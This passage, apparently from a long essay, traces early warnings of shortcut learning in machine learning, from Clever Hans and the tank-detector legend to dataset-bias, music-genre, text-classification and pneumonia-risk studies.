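This happens because most errors occur in people close to the line between ill and well, and a study that compares obviously ill patients with people who have a different problem altogether includes few such cases. Real data show such differences too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with how common the disease was. In another study they cite, a positive exercise test for coronary artery disease multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure,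 but only by 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure.

Doctors could predict that accuracy would change when a test was used on a different group of patients, and often in which direction. A test developed among patients whom doctors already suspect of having a disease will typically miss more cases, and raise fewer false alarms, when used to screen the general population. The recommended precaution was to evaluate the test on the kind of people who would take it.

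The spectrum effect is a weaker prediction of shortcut learning because it can occur without a misleading cue. A blood-sugar test measures the right thing but still makes more mistakes in a population with many borderline cases. However, the study design that causes the spectrum effect easily causes shortcut learning too. If the new test had been a model trained on photographs of throats, any difference between the two clinics, such as the camera or the lighting, would have separated the infected patients from the rest.

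### Guarantees for unchanged conditions

The mathematical theory of machine learning never ruled such failures out. Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), one of the founding papers of that theory, showed how a learner with enough examples can reach a rule that is probably approximately correct. The guarantee covers new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. For other distributions, elementary probability gives only a limit on the damage:

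$$\left|R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\right|\le \sup_A\left|P(A)-Q(A)\right|$$

Here $R_P(f)$ and $R_Q(f)$ are a model's error rates under the old distribution $P$ and the new distribution $Q$. The right-hand side is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one event $A$. In the two-cue example, the event whose probability changes most is "the shortcut disagrees with the label", which rises from 5% to 50%. The error rate of the model that follows the shortcut rises by the same amount, which is the largest increase the limit allows.

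Statisticians often took such assumptions on trust. *On the history and use of some standard statistical models* (2008) remarks that the assumption that observations are independent received much less attention than the assumption that they follow a bell curve. It quotes the statistician William Kruskal, who called independence "fragile" and gave ignorance as one reason people assume it so casually. For example, a thousand X-rays from one scanner are not independent draws from the world's X-rays, because any quirk of that scanner affects them all.

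Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) addresses covariate shift, in which the inputs $x$ have a different distribution in training and in use, but the probability of each label given the input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. For example, older patients might become more common without the disease becoming more or less likely at any age. Shimodaira weights each training example by $q_1(x)/q_0(x)$, where $q_0$ is the density of the inputs in training and $q_1$ is their density in use, so that inputs more common in use than in training count for more.

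Geirhos and colleagues listed covariate shift among the older names for shortcut learning or parts of it, but the remedy for covariate shift, reweighting the training cases, fails in both of the simple examples so far. In the example with two cues, the cues disagree in 23% of cases in training and 50% in use, so each training case where they disagree gets a weight of about 2.2. The shortcut is still right in 19 of every 23 disagreements after reweighting, so the model keeps following it. The harm comes from a change in $p(y\mid x)$, which covariate shift assumes is fixed.

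In the stars and moons example, $p(y\mid x)$ is fixed, because a star is labeled a star wherever it appears. But the training set has no stars in the top left quarter of the picture, so the formula would require dividing by zero, and reweighting cannot make up for the missing examples.

### Prediction without causes

Someone who only wants good predictions can object that none of this matters. The best-known defence of that attitude is *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), by the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman. One culture, he wrote, assumes that a particular random process generated the data and interprets its parameters. The other treats the process as unknown and judges an algorithm by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman thought that most statisticians belonged to the first culture and that it had led them to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions.

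Spurious correlations are often still useful for prediction. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night and the height of the tides are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Statisticians would call this correlation spurious because lighting up the beach would not change the tide. But the moon will continue to affect both, so a model that predicts tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

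Even an unstable cue can be worth using. In the two-cue example, if a share $q$ of the cases in use come from the changed conditions, the model that follows the shortcut scores $0.95(1-q)+0.5q$, and the model that uses the true cue scores 0.8. The shortcut model scores higher as long as $q$ is below one third. A developer who had good reason to expect changed conditions in only a tenth of cases, and who considered all mistakes equally serious, would be right to choose it.

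The objection therefore holds when the link between cue and label will persist in use, or will fail so rarely that the gains outweigh the losses. A held-out test cannot establish either. Breiman acknowledged that the theory behind his preferred algorithms makes one assumption, that the data are i.i.d. The statistician David Cox replied in the same issue that people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in which the data arose.

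David Hand criticized machine learning directly in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). He argued that simple methods usually achieve most of the available accuracy, and that the small extra gains from sophisticated methods may be outweighed by problems that standard comparisons ignore, including populations that change over time, unrepresentative samples and wrong labels. In one of his examples, which used personal loans at a British bank, a more flexible model initially outperformed a simple linear one but lost its advantage over time.

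Hand's article came close to predicting the kind of failure now called shortcut learning. It concerned trained classifiers and appeared in a major statistics journal more than a decade before shortcut learning had its name. But Hand was mainly warning that gains would shrink, and losing a modest gain is a much smaller failure than falling from 100% to chance.

### Several good cues at once

People therefore did know the mechanism, and by 2006 they included people who wrote about classifiers. Their theory was much less useful for predicting which cue a model would use.

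Epidemiologists choose named variables, such as age or hospital, and can consider which ones might mislead them. A network given a picture of 200 by 200 pixels receives 40,000 numbers, none of them labelled "location". The two-cue calculation also assumes that someone has already identified the cues and measured their reliability.

Breiman noticed that very different models often reach about the same error rate on the same data. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

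The stars and moons are an extreme case, because the log-odds formula gives shape and location each an infinite weight, so it cannot rank them. The formula also has no term for the network's architecture or for how easily the network can extract each cue, and both affect which cue it learns.

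## What the Clever Hans case and the tank story predicted

Engineers who had never read a statistics journal could still have come across the idea of a misleading cue in two especially popular stories. In the first, which is true and well documented, a horse in Berlin seems to do arithmetic but is really watching its questioners. In the second, which probably never happened, an army trains a neural network to find tanks, and the network learns to recognise the weather instead.

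### The horse that could add fractions

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed his horse Hans to visitors in a Berlin courtyard every day, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. When someone asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He also seemed to read German, tell the time and name the notes in a chord. Von Osten had taught him for four years, rewarding right answers with bread and carrots.

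Hans passed the obvious tests, answering questions from strangers even while his owner was away. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for tricks and found none. Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments that explained how Hans did it, and *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes them in detail.

Pfungst first tested whether Hans could answer without help. In some trials the questioner knew the answer, and in others nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame Hans's failures on tiredness or mood.

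| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |

Hans clearly needed something from the questioner. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders to find out whether it was something he saw. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he couldn't. In another 11 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had managed to look, because the horse strained to see round the blinders.

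An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how a weak control can mislead. Hans may have peeked in 39 of those 108 trials, and he answered 72% of the 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see. This put Hans's accuracy without seeing anyone at about 53%, which would have suggested that he did not need to see to answer correctly.

Pfungst spotted the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to look at the horse's hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. They were unaware of both movements. Pfungst confirmed that these were the cues by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. Twenty-six trials of this sort gave similar results.

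Von Osten had rewarded correct answers, which Hans could give by doing sums or by watching people. The rewards did not favour either method, just as the star-and-moon pictures did not favour shape over location. Pfungst called the result the "unintentional by-product of an unsuccessful attempt at real education". Testing Hans with new questions and new questioners was much like an i.i.d. test, because the new questioners also knew the answers and made the same movements.

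### Who had expected the head movements?

Performing animals that responded to their trainers' signals were already well known in 1904. Pfungst found accounts of calculating horses from the sixteenth century onwards, and of learned dogs from the sixth. A mare called Rosa was doing a similar act in a Berlin vaudeville at the time, and Stumpf, sitting at the side, saw her exhibitor bend forward to stop her tapping. The general explanation, that Hans was relying on signals, was therefore foreseeable, and the men who examined him in September looked for them.

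Observers had much more trouble identifying the particular signal. People suggested von Osten's slouch hat, his long coat, a hand reaching for carrots, eye movements, tone of voice, smell, body heat and electricity passing through the ground. Stumpf expected some kind of unconscious whisper and doubted that a horse could see a movement that a circus manager had missed. After he published the answer, several people claimed that they had said so all along. Stumpf was unimpressed, since "every manner of supposition had been advanced" by then and one of them was bound to be nearly right.

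Pfungst could test for signals from the questioner before he knew what they were. He made sure that nobody present knew the answer, which blocked every signal a questioner could give, including those nobody had thought of. He could then narrow the search to one sense and finally to one movement. This is good evidence that a general warning can be specific enough to act on.

Experimental psychologists adopted the same precaution. They often test animals in an apparatus with no trainer nearby, or make sure that nobody in the room knows the right response. In 2004 Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Julia Fischer tested Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew more than 200 words, by having him fetch objects from an adjacent room, where his owner could not guide his choice. Experiments on people are often double-blind for the same reason, meaning neither the participant nor the experimenter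 knows which treatment the participant is getting.

Animals don't always use a cue that people offer them. In 2013 Péter Pongrácz and colleagues asked dog owners to try to influence which of two objects their dogs chose while an experimenter pointed at one. The experimenter's pointing had the stronger effect whatever the owners did. The Clever Hans case is a good reason to check for such cues, but we can't infer from it whether a given animal has used one.

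### Rats, paint and photographs

Geirhos and colleagues tell a different animal story, in which rats learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by distinguishing subtle shades of colour on its walls. This surprised the experimenters because rats have poor colour vision. But each colour of paint had its own smell, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

The rats are a closer match for machine learning than Hans is, because their cue was in the materials rather than supplied by a person, but the evidence is much weaker. The paper relies on something Nicholas Rawlins told co-author Felix Wichmann in the early 1990s, which was confirmed by email in 2019. It gives no date for the experiment, no number of rats and no published account. The story may well be true, but it cannot count as a dated warning.

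Both stories support the inference that a machine's right answer does not show how the machine reached it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend that researchers adopt a version of Morgan's Canon, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's 1903 rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a simpler one would do. In their version, researchers should not credit a model with understanding a scene if it could have got the same score from a simple correlation.

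One way to apply the rule is to look for success that the intended ability could not explain. Von Osten taught his lessons in strict order and never moved on from 4 to 5 until he thought Hans had mastered 4. Pfungst remarked that von Osten would have been shocked if he had skipped ahead and asked Hans for the logarithm of 1,000. Hans would presumably have tapped 3, because von Osten knew the answer. Machine-learning researchers have run the equivalent test by having models answer questions about films they were never shown.

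Other parts of the comparison fail. Hans got his cue from a person who was reacting to his tapping, whereas a photograph doesn't react to a classifier. All his cues also came from the questioner, so an experimenter could block them all by using a questioner who didn't know the answer. The cues in a dataset have no single source that can be blocked this way. For example, a hospital's watermark stays on an X-ray whether or not the person running the test knows the diagnosis.

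Hans could have performed in any city where his questioners knew the answers and stood where he could see them, but a model that relies on a watermark fails at a hospital that doesn't use one. Someone who followed the Berlin experiments literally would therefore have thought to hide the answers, but might not have thought to test the model somewhere else.

The Clever Hans case was an early warning, and Pfungst tested it very thoroughly. But it was a warning to psychologists about animals and the people around them. Readers had to apply it to machines on their own, as Bob Sturm later did when he called music classifiers that relied on irrelevant cues "horses".

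### The army's tank detector

The tank story needs no such step, because it is already about a neural network. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told it in a 1992 article, *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. In their version, the army photographed a wood with and without tanks partly hidden behind the trees, and trained a network to tell the two sets apart. The network also did well on pictures from each set that had been left out of training. But when the researchers took more pictures in the same wood, the network failed completely on them. Someone then noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one.

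The Dreyfuses' account contains nearly everything in the modern definition of a shortcut, and it appeared 28 years before Geirhos and colleagues' paper.

Gwern Branwen spent years looking for the original event. Branwen collected dozens of versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay begun in 2011 and much expanded since, and concluded that it almost certainly did not happen as people tell it. Tellers who cite a source at all usually cite a recent retelling, such as the Dreyfuses', and the story could not be traced further from there. Forum users who searched for it in *machine learning and unintended consequences* also found nothing in print before 1992, although Hubert Dreyfus seems to have told a similar story in a television documentary in November 1991.

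The tank story most likely began with a question at a conference. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, about a meeting in Los Angeles roughly fifty years earlier. A speaker there described training a network to detect tanks in pictures of a field. Fredkin recalled saying that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network might just be telling a bright picture from a dim one.

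If Fredkin remembered this correctly, he showed remarkable foresight, since he named the dataset and the cue before anyone had reported a failure. But the only record is an email from half a century later, when the tank story was already famous. Fredkin also did not say that anyone had checked whether he was right.

He may have been wrong. Philco-Ford ran a real tank project at about the right time, in 1962 and 1963. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall described it in 1964 and reported no such failure. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. Branwen suspects that this was the work Fredkin heard about, though no document confirms it.

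The Philco-Ford network probably could not have relied on overall brightness, because the researchers first put the photographs through a Laplacian filter. A simple version of this filter replaces each pixel's value $x$ with

$$4x-(x_{\text{up}}+x_{\text{down}}+x_{\text{left}}+x_{\text{right}}).$$

If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount $c$, the filter's output changes by $4c-4c=0$. The filter keeps edges and discards overall brightness, which a 1962 report on the project mentions as an advantage. Shadows have edges too, so the filter alone would not have removed every difference between sunny and cloudy photographs, but Branwen thinks the photographs were taken under similar lighting. The legend may therefore have grown out of a sensible objection that the researchers had already dealt with.

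### How the story changed

Later versions of the tank story differ in almost every detail. The tanks appear on sunny days in some versions and on cloudy days in others. In other versions, the network learns the angle of the shadows, because the army used the range only in the morning, or it separates glamorous pictures of friendly tanks from blurry spy photographs of enemy ones. The researchers discover the mistake within hours, when the Pentagon runs its own tests, or in front of an audience of officers. One man recalls hearing a version about pigeons in 1984.

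Some of these changes alter which problem the story illustrates. In several versions, the network fails as soon as the researchers try it on pictures outside the training set, which could be ordinary overfitting. Only versions like the Dreyfuses', in which the network first passes a held-out test, describe a shortcut.

People who told the tank story also drew different lessons from it. The Dreyfus brothers thought that a network would have to resemble a human brain, even in its upbringing, to generalise as people do, which gave engineers nothing practical to try. Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell, who used networks to analyse chemical measurements, told the story in a 1994 tutorial and advised readers to choose training and test examples that covered the relevant variation. This was practical advice, but it assumed that readers could tell which variation was relevant.

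Caveats about the story also appeared in some versions and not in others. The Dreyfuses' article calls it a "legend", but Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015) points out that Hubert Dreyfus printed nearly the same passage without that word in a book published the same year as the article. The AI Incident Database has since listed the story as an incident, under the title *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and includes Branwen's debunking among the reports on it.

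Yudkowsky's 2008 version was the most influential. In it, researchers had 200 photographs and held out half of them. Their network classified all the held-out photographs correctly, but the Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance. Yudkowsky said he had never found an original source, but he thought the parable illustrated a fundamental problem for the whole of AI, and he used it again in a chapter on AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe. His general point, that good results on the developers' own examples don't establish what a system has learned, doesn't depend on the story being true. But the story gave readers no evidence of how often this happens to actual networks.

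### Bach's whole notes

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told a story that is more likely to be true. In the filmed interview *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research* (Minsky, 2011), he recalled a friend in Italy who trained a perceptron, an early type of neural network, to distinguish scores of chorales by Bach from scores of chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky looked through the pages and noticed that in one bottom corner, one set had single whole notes where the other usually had four quarter notes. The perceptron could therefore have sorted the pages using that corner alone. Minsky suggested this to his friend, who went through the data and agreed.

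Unlike the tellers of the tank story, Minsky said that he was there and that somebody checked. He also found the cue just by looking at the data. But he was speaking decades later, gave no name or date, and was unsure whether the notes were at the bottom left or the bottom right. Immediately afterwards he told the tank story, which he set at an unnamed American research institution and explained by two rolls of film developed differently.

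If he remembered correctly, at least one leading researcher knew from experience that a trained network could rely on an incidental feature of the page. The word "embarrassing" in the interview's title suggests why such knowledge might not spread. Researchers have little reason to publish a mistake like this, and an unpublished mistake is of little use to people who didn't see it happen.

### Warning or folklore?

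The tank story is evidence of what people expected, whether or not it is true. By the 1990s philosophers, chemists and computing lecturers were telling it to students, and audiences evidently found it plausible. In the story, a neural network fails because of how people collected the data, and in the best versions a held-out test doesn't reveal the problem. This is strong evidence that shortcut learning was foreseeable as a general type of failure, and that the idea had reached people who built models.

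A story known to be doubtful is easy to enjoy and then ignore. Kaufman notes that it lets the listener feel superior to the experts. The researchers in it make a blunder that seems easy to avoid, and the ending is funny. Branwen objects that a myth is not evidence of how common or serious the problem is, and that researchers developing ways to detect it need real cases to work on. Branwen also thinks modern networks would be unlikely to make this exact mistake.

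These two views are compatible. The story could have taught people that such failures were possible without giving them a reason to expect one in their own work. That it gave them no such reason is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured what listeners learned from it, but one researcher has described making the mistake even though he already knew the story.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, was working on a project to recognise 54 classes of insect. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, sorted by class into boxes, and his student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer, showed that the classifier was using the bubbles, not the insects.

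Dietterich, whose account Branwen quotes, was mortified to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". His account is brief and informal and gives no accuracy figures, but he was describing his own project and had little to gain by inventing it. He knew the general danger but did not connect it with students working through boxes in the obvious order. People are also much less likely to suspect bubbles than the weather in the tank story.

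Yet Dietterich could have guarded against the bubbles without thinking of them. The lesson he drew was to randomise always, even without knowing what one is controlling for. If the students had photographed the vials in random order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many kinds of insect and would have been little help in telling them apart. This would have required some extra handling of vials. The team could have done it only because it was taking the pictures itself, and researchers who train on other people's photographs can't.

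## Shortcuts documented in machine learning before 2019

From about 2005, some researchers who used other people's datasets began to measure the misleading cues in them. Their studies are much better evidence than the tank story because they have dates, named datasets and figures.

### Objects and their backgrounds

In the mid-2000s, computer vision researchers often compared their object-recognition programs on Caltech 101, a collection of pictures of 101 kinds of object. The best accuracy rose from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006. That year, Ponce, Berg and colleagues questioned in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* how much of this gain was progress in recognising objects.

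Antonio Torralba, one of Ponce's co-authors, averaged all the pictures of each kind of object. Many of the objects were still recognisable in the averages, because they were usually in the middle of the picture, at the same size and in the same pose. If their position and pose had varied, the averages would have been nearly uniform. Ponce and colleagues described shortcut learning, without using the name, when they warned that some algorithms might exploit regularities like these and then fail on pictures without them.

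Vision researchers also had an out-of-distribution test by 2005. That year's PASCAL challenge, a competition to recognise motorbikes, bicycles, cars and people, had two test sets. One was a random split of the collection that supplied the training pictures, and the other came from new sources such as Google image search. Programs did worse on the new pictures. But the organisers had deliberately made that set harder, with more clutter and more varied poses, so the lower scores did not prove that the programs relied on misleading cues.

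In a more direct experiment, a team led by Jianguo Zhang used the object locations marked in the competition's pictures to separate each object's visual features from those of its background. A classifier given only the background features could often tell which kind of object a picture from the random split contained, but on the pictures from new sources it performed close to chance for bicycles.

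This established a correlation but did not show that a classifier given the whole picture would use it. To test this, the team trained a classifier on the original pictures and tested it on pictures with background features taken from other pictures, so that a face might have the background of a car. Performance fell drastically, although the swap also changed the amount of clutter, which may explain some of the drop. Shuffling the backgrounds during training tended to make the classifier more robust, and it still did well on the original pictures.

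Ponce and colleagues warned that a program might fail when a car appeared in a field instead of on a street. One team in the competition had already avoided this problem by training only on the objects themselves. The warning came from thirteen researchers at eight institutions in three countries, so it was hardly obscure among vision researchers. But Zhang's team had tested a support vector machine, a method that draws a boundary between classes, on hand-designed features, and had not tested a neural network.

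### Name that dataset

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) invited readers to guess which of twelve well-known datasets a picture came from. Most people in their own laboratories got more than 75% right. They then trained a support vector machine on 1,000 pictures from each dataset. It classified new pictures by source correctly 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

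Some datasets had more streets and others more landscapes, which made them easier to tell apart. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from the images in five datasets. The classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars also differed between datasets; for example, Caltech 101 mostly showed them from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

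To measure how much this mattered, they trained one classifier on each of six datasets to find pictures of cars, and tested each classifier on all six. The scores below are average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them.

| Source of test pictures | Classifier trained on the same dataset | Average of classifiers trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|
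| SUN09 | 28.2% | 10.6% |
| LabelMe | 34.0% | 28.5% |
| PASCAL | 35.2% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4% | 29.4% |
| Caltech 101 | 96.9% | 39.4% |
| MSRC | 68.4% | 34.1% |
| Average | 53.4% | 27.5% |

On average, a classifier lost about half its score when it was tested on another dataset. The large differences in difficulty between datasets can't explain this drop, because each set of test pictures counts equally in both the same-dataset and cross-dataset averages.

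Not all of this loss came from shortcuts. As Torralba and Efros pointed out, if the only cars in a dataset are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will learn from it to recognise a family saloon from the side. That dataset lacks the necessary examples, and the classifier may not have used any misleading cue.

Their example of boats is much closer to a shortcut. Photographs of boats nearly always include water, so a "lazy classifier" could respond to the water and ignore the boat. They suggested adding many pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats. They did not test this prediction because it would have required a huge number of labelled pictures, but they ran a related experiment. They kept each dataset's own cars and drew the pictures without cars from all six datasets. Scores fell by 16 to 20% for three datasets and fell little or not at all for the other three.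 The large drops occurred because the classifiers labelled some of the pictures from other datasets as cars.

Torralba and Efros also distinguished dataset bias from "creeping overfitting", the familiar problem of methods becoming tuned to a popular test set. They thought that changing the test set regularly or keeping it secret could largely solve this. Neither measure would help if the whole dataset was a poor sample of the world. Their warning about dataset bias therefore covered shortcuts, unlike most warnings about overfitting.

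Torralba and Efros presented the paper at CVPR, a leading vision conference, and complained that almost nobody tested programs across datasets. On the paper's web page, they later listed "a few heroic efforts" they had since learned of. A year after the paper, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues called such bias "now well-known" in computer vision in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*. Torralba and Efros were two of the five authors, so they were partly judging the success of their own warning. Still, the 2012 statement came from people who knew the field well, and it makes ignorance a poor excuse for vision researchers after that year.

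### Horses in music

Research on music genre recognition also had a standard dataset. GTZAN, which dates from 2002, has 1,000 30-second excerpts, divided equally among ten genres. Sturm (2012), in *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition*, rebuilt two leading systems, which scored 78% and 82% on GTZAN, and looked for evidence that they recognised genre.

He started with a western swing song by Bob Wills, which both systems correctly labelled as country. He divided the sound into 90 frequency bands and switched some of them off. Many of his changes were hard to hear, and people can recognise country music even on a bad radio. But by varying which bands were off, he got one system to give the song each of the ten labels and the other to give it eight of them.

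In another experiment, Sturm combined short loops of recorded instruments at random until each system had assigned an excerpt to each genre with high confidence. He played the resulting 20 excerpts to 20 people who had correctly identified the genres of ten real recordings. On average, they agreed with the systems on 1.85 of the 20 excerpts, compared with 2 expected from guessing. Most of them thought an excerpt that one system had classified as reggae was country, because of its prominent banjo.

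Both experiments are good evidence that the systems depended on properties of the sound that matter little to human listeners, but both have limits. Sturm searched for filters that would change the label, so his results do not measure how often ordinary differences between recordings would change it. The random mixtures were unlike any real music, and the systems had to choose one of ten genres. A system might do badly on them and still use sensible cues on real songs.

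*How music listening programs can be easily fooled* describes a clearer case, which Sturm had found by 2014. A system that seemed to recognise seven dance rhythms with 88% accuracy had learned to rely on tempo, which was strongly correlated with the labels in its dataset. When Sturm slightly changed the speed of the test music, the system did no better than chance.

This was one of the systems he called "horses", after Clever Hans. In *On horses in MIR*, a message to other music researchers, Sturm (2014) explained that he did not mean the name as an insult, because a horse may be all that its user needs. For example, a program that sorts dance music by tempo could be useful to a dance teacher even if it has no concept of a waltz. One respondent, Thibault Langlois, blamed the datasets and suggested training on a large separate collection and using the standard one only for testing, which is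 external validation.

Unlike most early warnings, Sturm's work also counted how other researchers had tested their systems. *Classification Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2013) reports that 82% of 467 works on genre recognition used classification accuracy to evaluate systems (81% in an early version that covered fewer works). Reporting accuracy is reasonable, but few researchers also used a test that could reveal whether a system relied on irrelevant cues. According to the early version, about 20% tested their systems on more than one dataset, and only 3% altered the music in ways that would not stop a person from recognising the genre.

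Few researchers seem to have checked the data either. *The State of the Art Ten Years After a State of the Art* (Sturm, 2014) found that, of about 100 published works that used GTZAN, only five by people other than Sturm gave any sign that someone had listened to it. The dataset contained repeated recordings, wrong labels and distorted sound. If copies of one recording are in both the training and test sets, a system can score well by remembering it. This is a simpler problem than a shortcut, but it inflates accuracy in the same way.

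Neural networks had these problems too. Several papers had concluded from tests on GTZAN that features learned by deep networks were better than hand-designed ones. The workshop paper *Are deep neural networks really learning relevant features?* reports that accounting for the dataset's repeated recordings and artists changed those results dramatically.

Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, examined a deep network that had correctly labelled 190 of 206 recordings of ballroom music. He stretched or shortened each of the 190 in small steps, without changing its pitch, until the network mislabelled it. Changing the recordings' length by at most about 6% reduced the network's accuracy to chance, and changes of the same size chosen to help the network made its accuracy perfect. Raising or lowering the pitch by up to 16% had little effect.

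Sturm picked the most damaging change of speed for each recording, so a random change would cause fewer errors. When he tried 32 speeds within 15% of the original, the network still recognised 66% of the waltzes but only about 47% of the cha-chas. He also tested the network on regular bursts of noise. It was no more likely to label them a waltz when he stressed every third burst, as in a waltz, but it gave confident responses at particular speeds.

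### Words that gave the answer away

20 Newsgroups is a collection of messages from online discussion groups, long used in text research. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine to tell messages in an atheism group from those in a Christianity group. The classifier got 94.0% of held-out messages right.

They then examined its answers with LIME, an attribution method they had developed. LIME repeatedly removes random words from a message, records how the classifier's answer changes, and estimates from this how much each word mattered. Some of the most important words were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Even without the headers, the classifier could still use the names of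 people who posted often.

To measure the effect of the misleading words, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject and used them to compare the original classifier with one trained after they had removed many of those words.

| Classifier | Held-out messages | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing between the original and cleaned classifiers by the standard test would have picked the original, which did worse on web pages. Web pages differ from newsgroup messages in many ways, so misleading words may not account for all of the original classifier's fall to 57.3%. But both classifiers were tested on the same web pages, and the cleaned one scored 11.7 points higher.

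The problem was also cheap to reduce. Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME's explanations to people with no training in machine learning and asked them to delete words that looked irrelevant. After three rounds, which took each path of volunteers just under 11 minutes in total, the classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the volunteers had never seen. (The same paper's classifier of huskies and wolves became far better known.)

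Gururangan and colleagues found a similar problem in language inference in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). In this task, a program decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To create the most widely used dataset, paid workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

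"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" (2018) tested a simple classifier on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The classifier was trained on the second sentence alone, which should not be enough to determine the label, but it was right 67% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have been right about 34% of the time. Crowd workers in a hurry had often written false sentences using words such as "nobody", and true ones by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "animal".

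As with Zhang's backgrounds, this showed that the cue was in the data but not that better models used it. The researchers therefore tested leading neural networks on the examples the simple classifier had got wrong. The networks scored much lower on these than on the full test set, which is strong evidence that they had relied on the wording, although those examples could also be harder for other reasons.

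Shortcuts also appeared in visual question answering, in which a program answers questions about a picture. Goyal and colleagues reported in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017) that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, and they seldom asked about things that weren't there. A program could therefore answer "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" and score 87% without using the picture or the rest of the question. The researchers collected pairs of similar pictures for which the same question had different answers, and leading neural networks did worse on this balanced dataset.

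### Leaks and asthma

Data miners, who look for useful patterns in business and medical records, called a related problem leakage. *Leakage in Data Mining* (2011), by Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, defined it as information about the answer that a model could not legitimately have when people use it. For example, a model that predicts rain from whether people are carrying wet umbrellas would look excellent on old records but be useless for forecasting.

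Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a competition to detect breast cancer in which the patient's identification number helped to predict the diagnosis. As Ribeiro and colleagues note, the correlation was in both the training and the validation data. Kaufman and colleagues recommended checking whether each input would be available at the moment of prediction, which doesn't require anyone to guess which input is misleading. This check works best on tables, where each column has a name, and is less useful for photographs, where every pixel is available at the moment of prediction.

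The most troubling medical case began in the 1990s and reached a wide audience through Caruana and colleagues' *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat those at low risk as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.)

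Another system, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The correlation was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the model to send such patients home would deny them the treatment that had lowered the risk.

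The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried more that it might have learned other dangerous patterns nobody had noticed. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that people could read, asthma again lowered the predicted risk.

The asthma case was a warning about a neural network in particular, and people accepted a real loss of accuracy to act on it. It is weaker as a measurement because they inferred the network's reliance on asthma from another model. External validation could also have missed the problem if the second hospital sent its asthma patients to intensive care too.

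### How specific were the warnings, and who read them?

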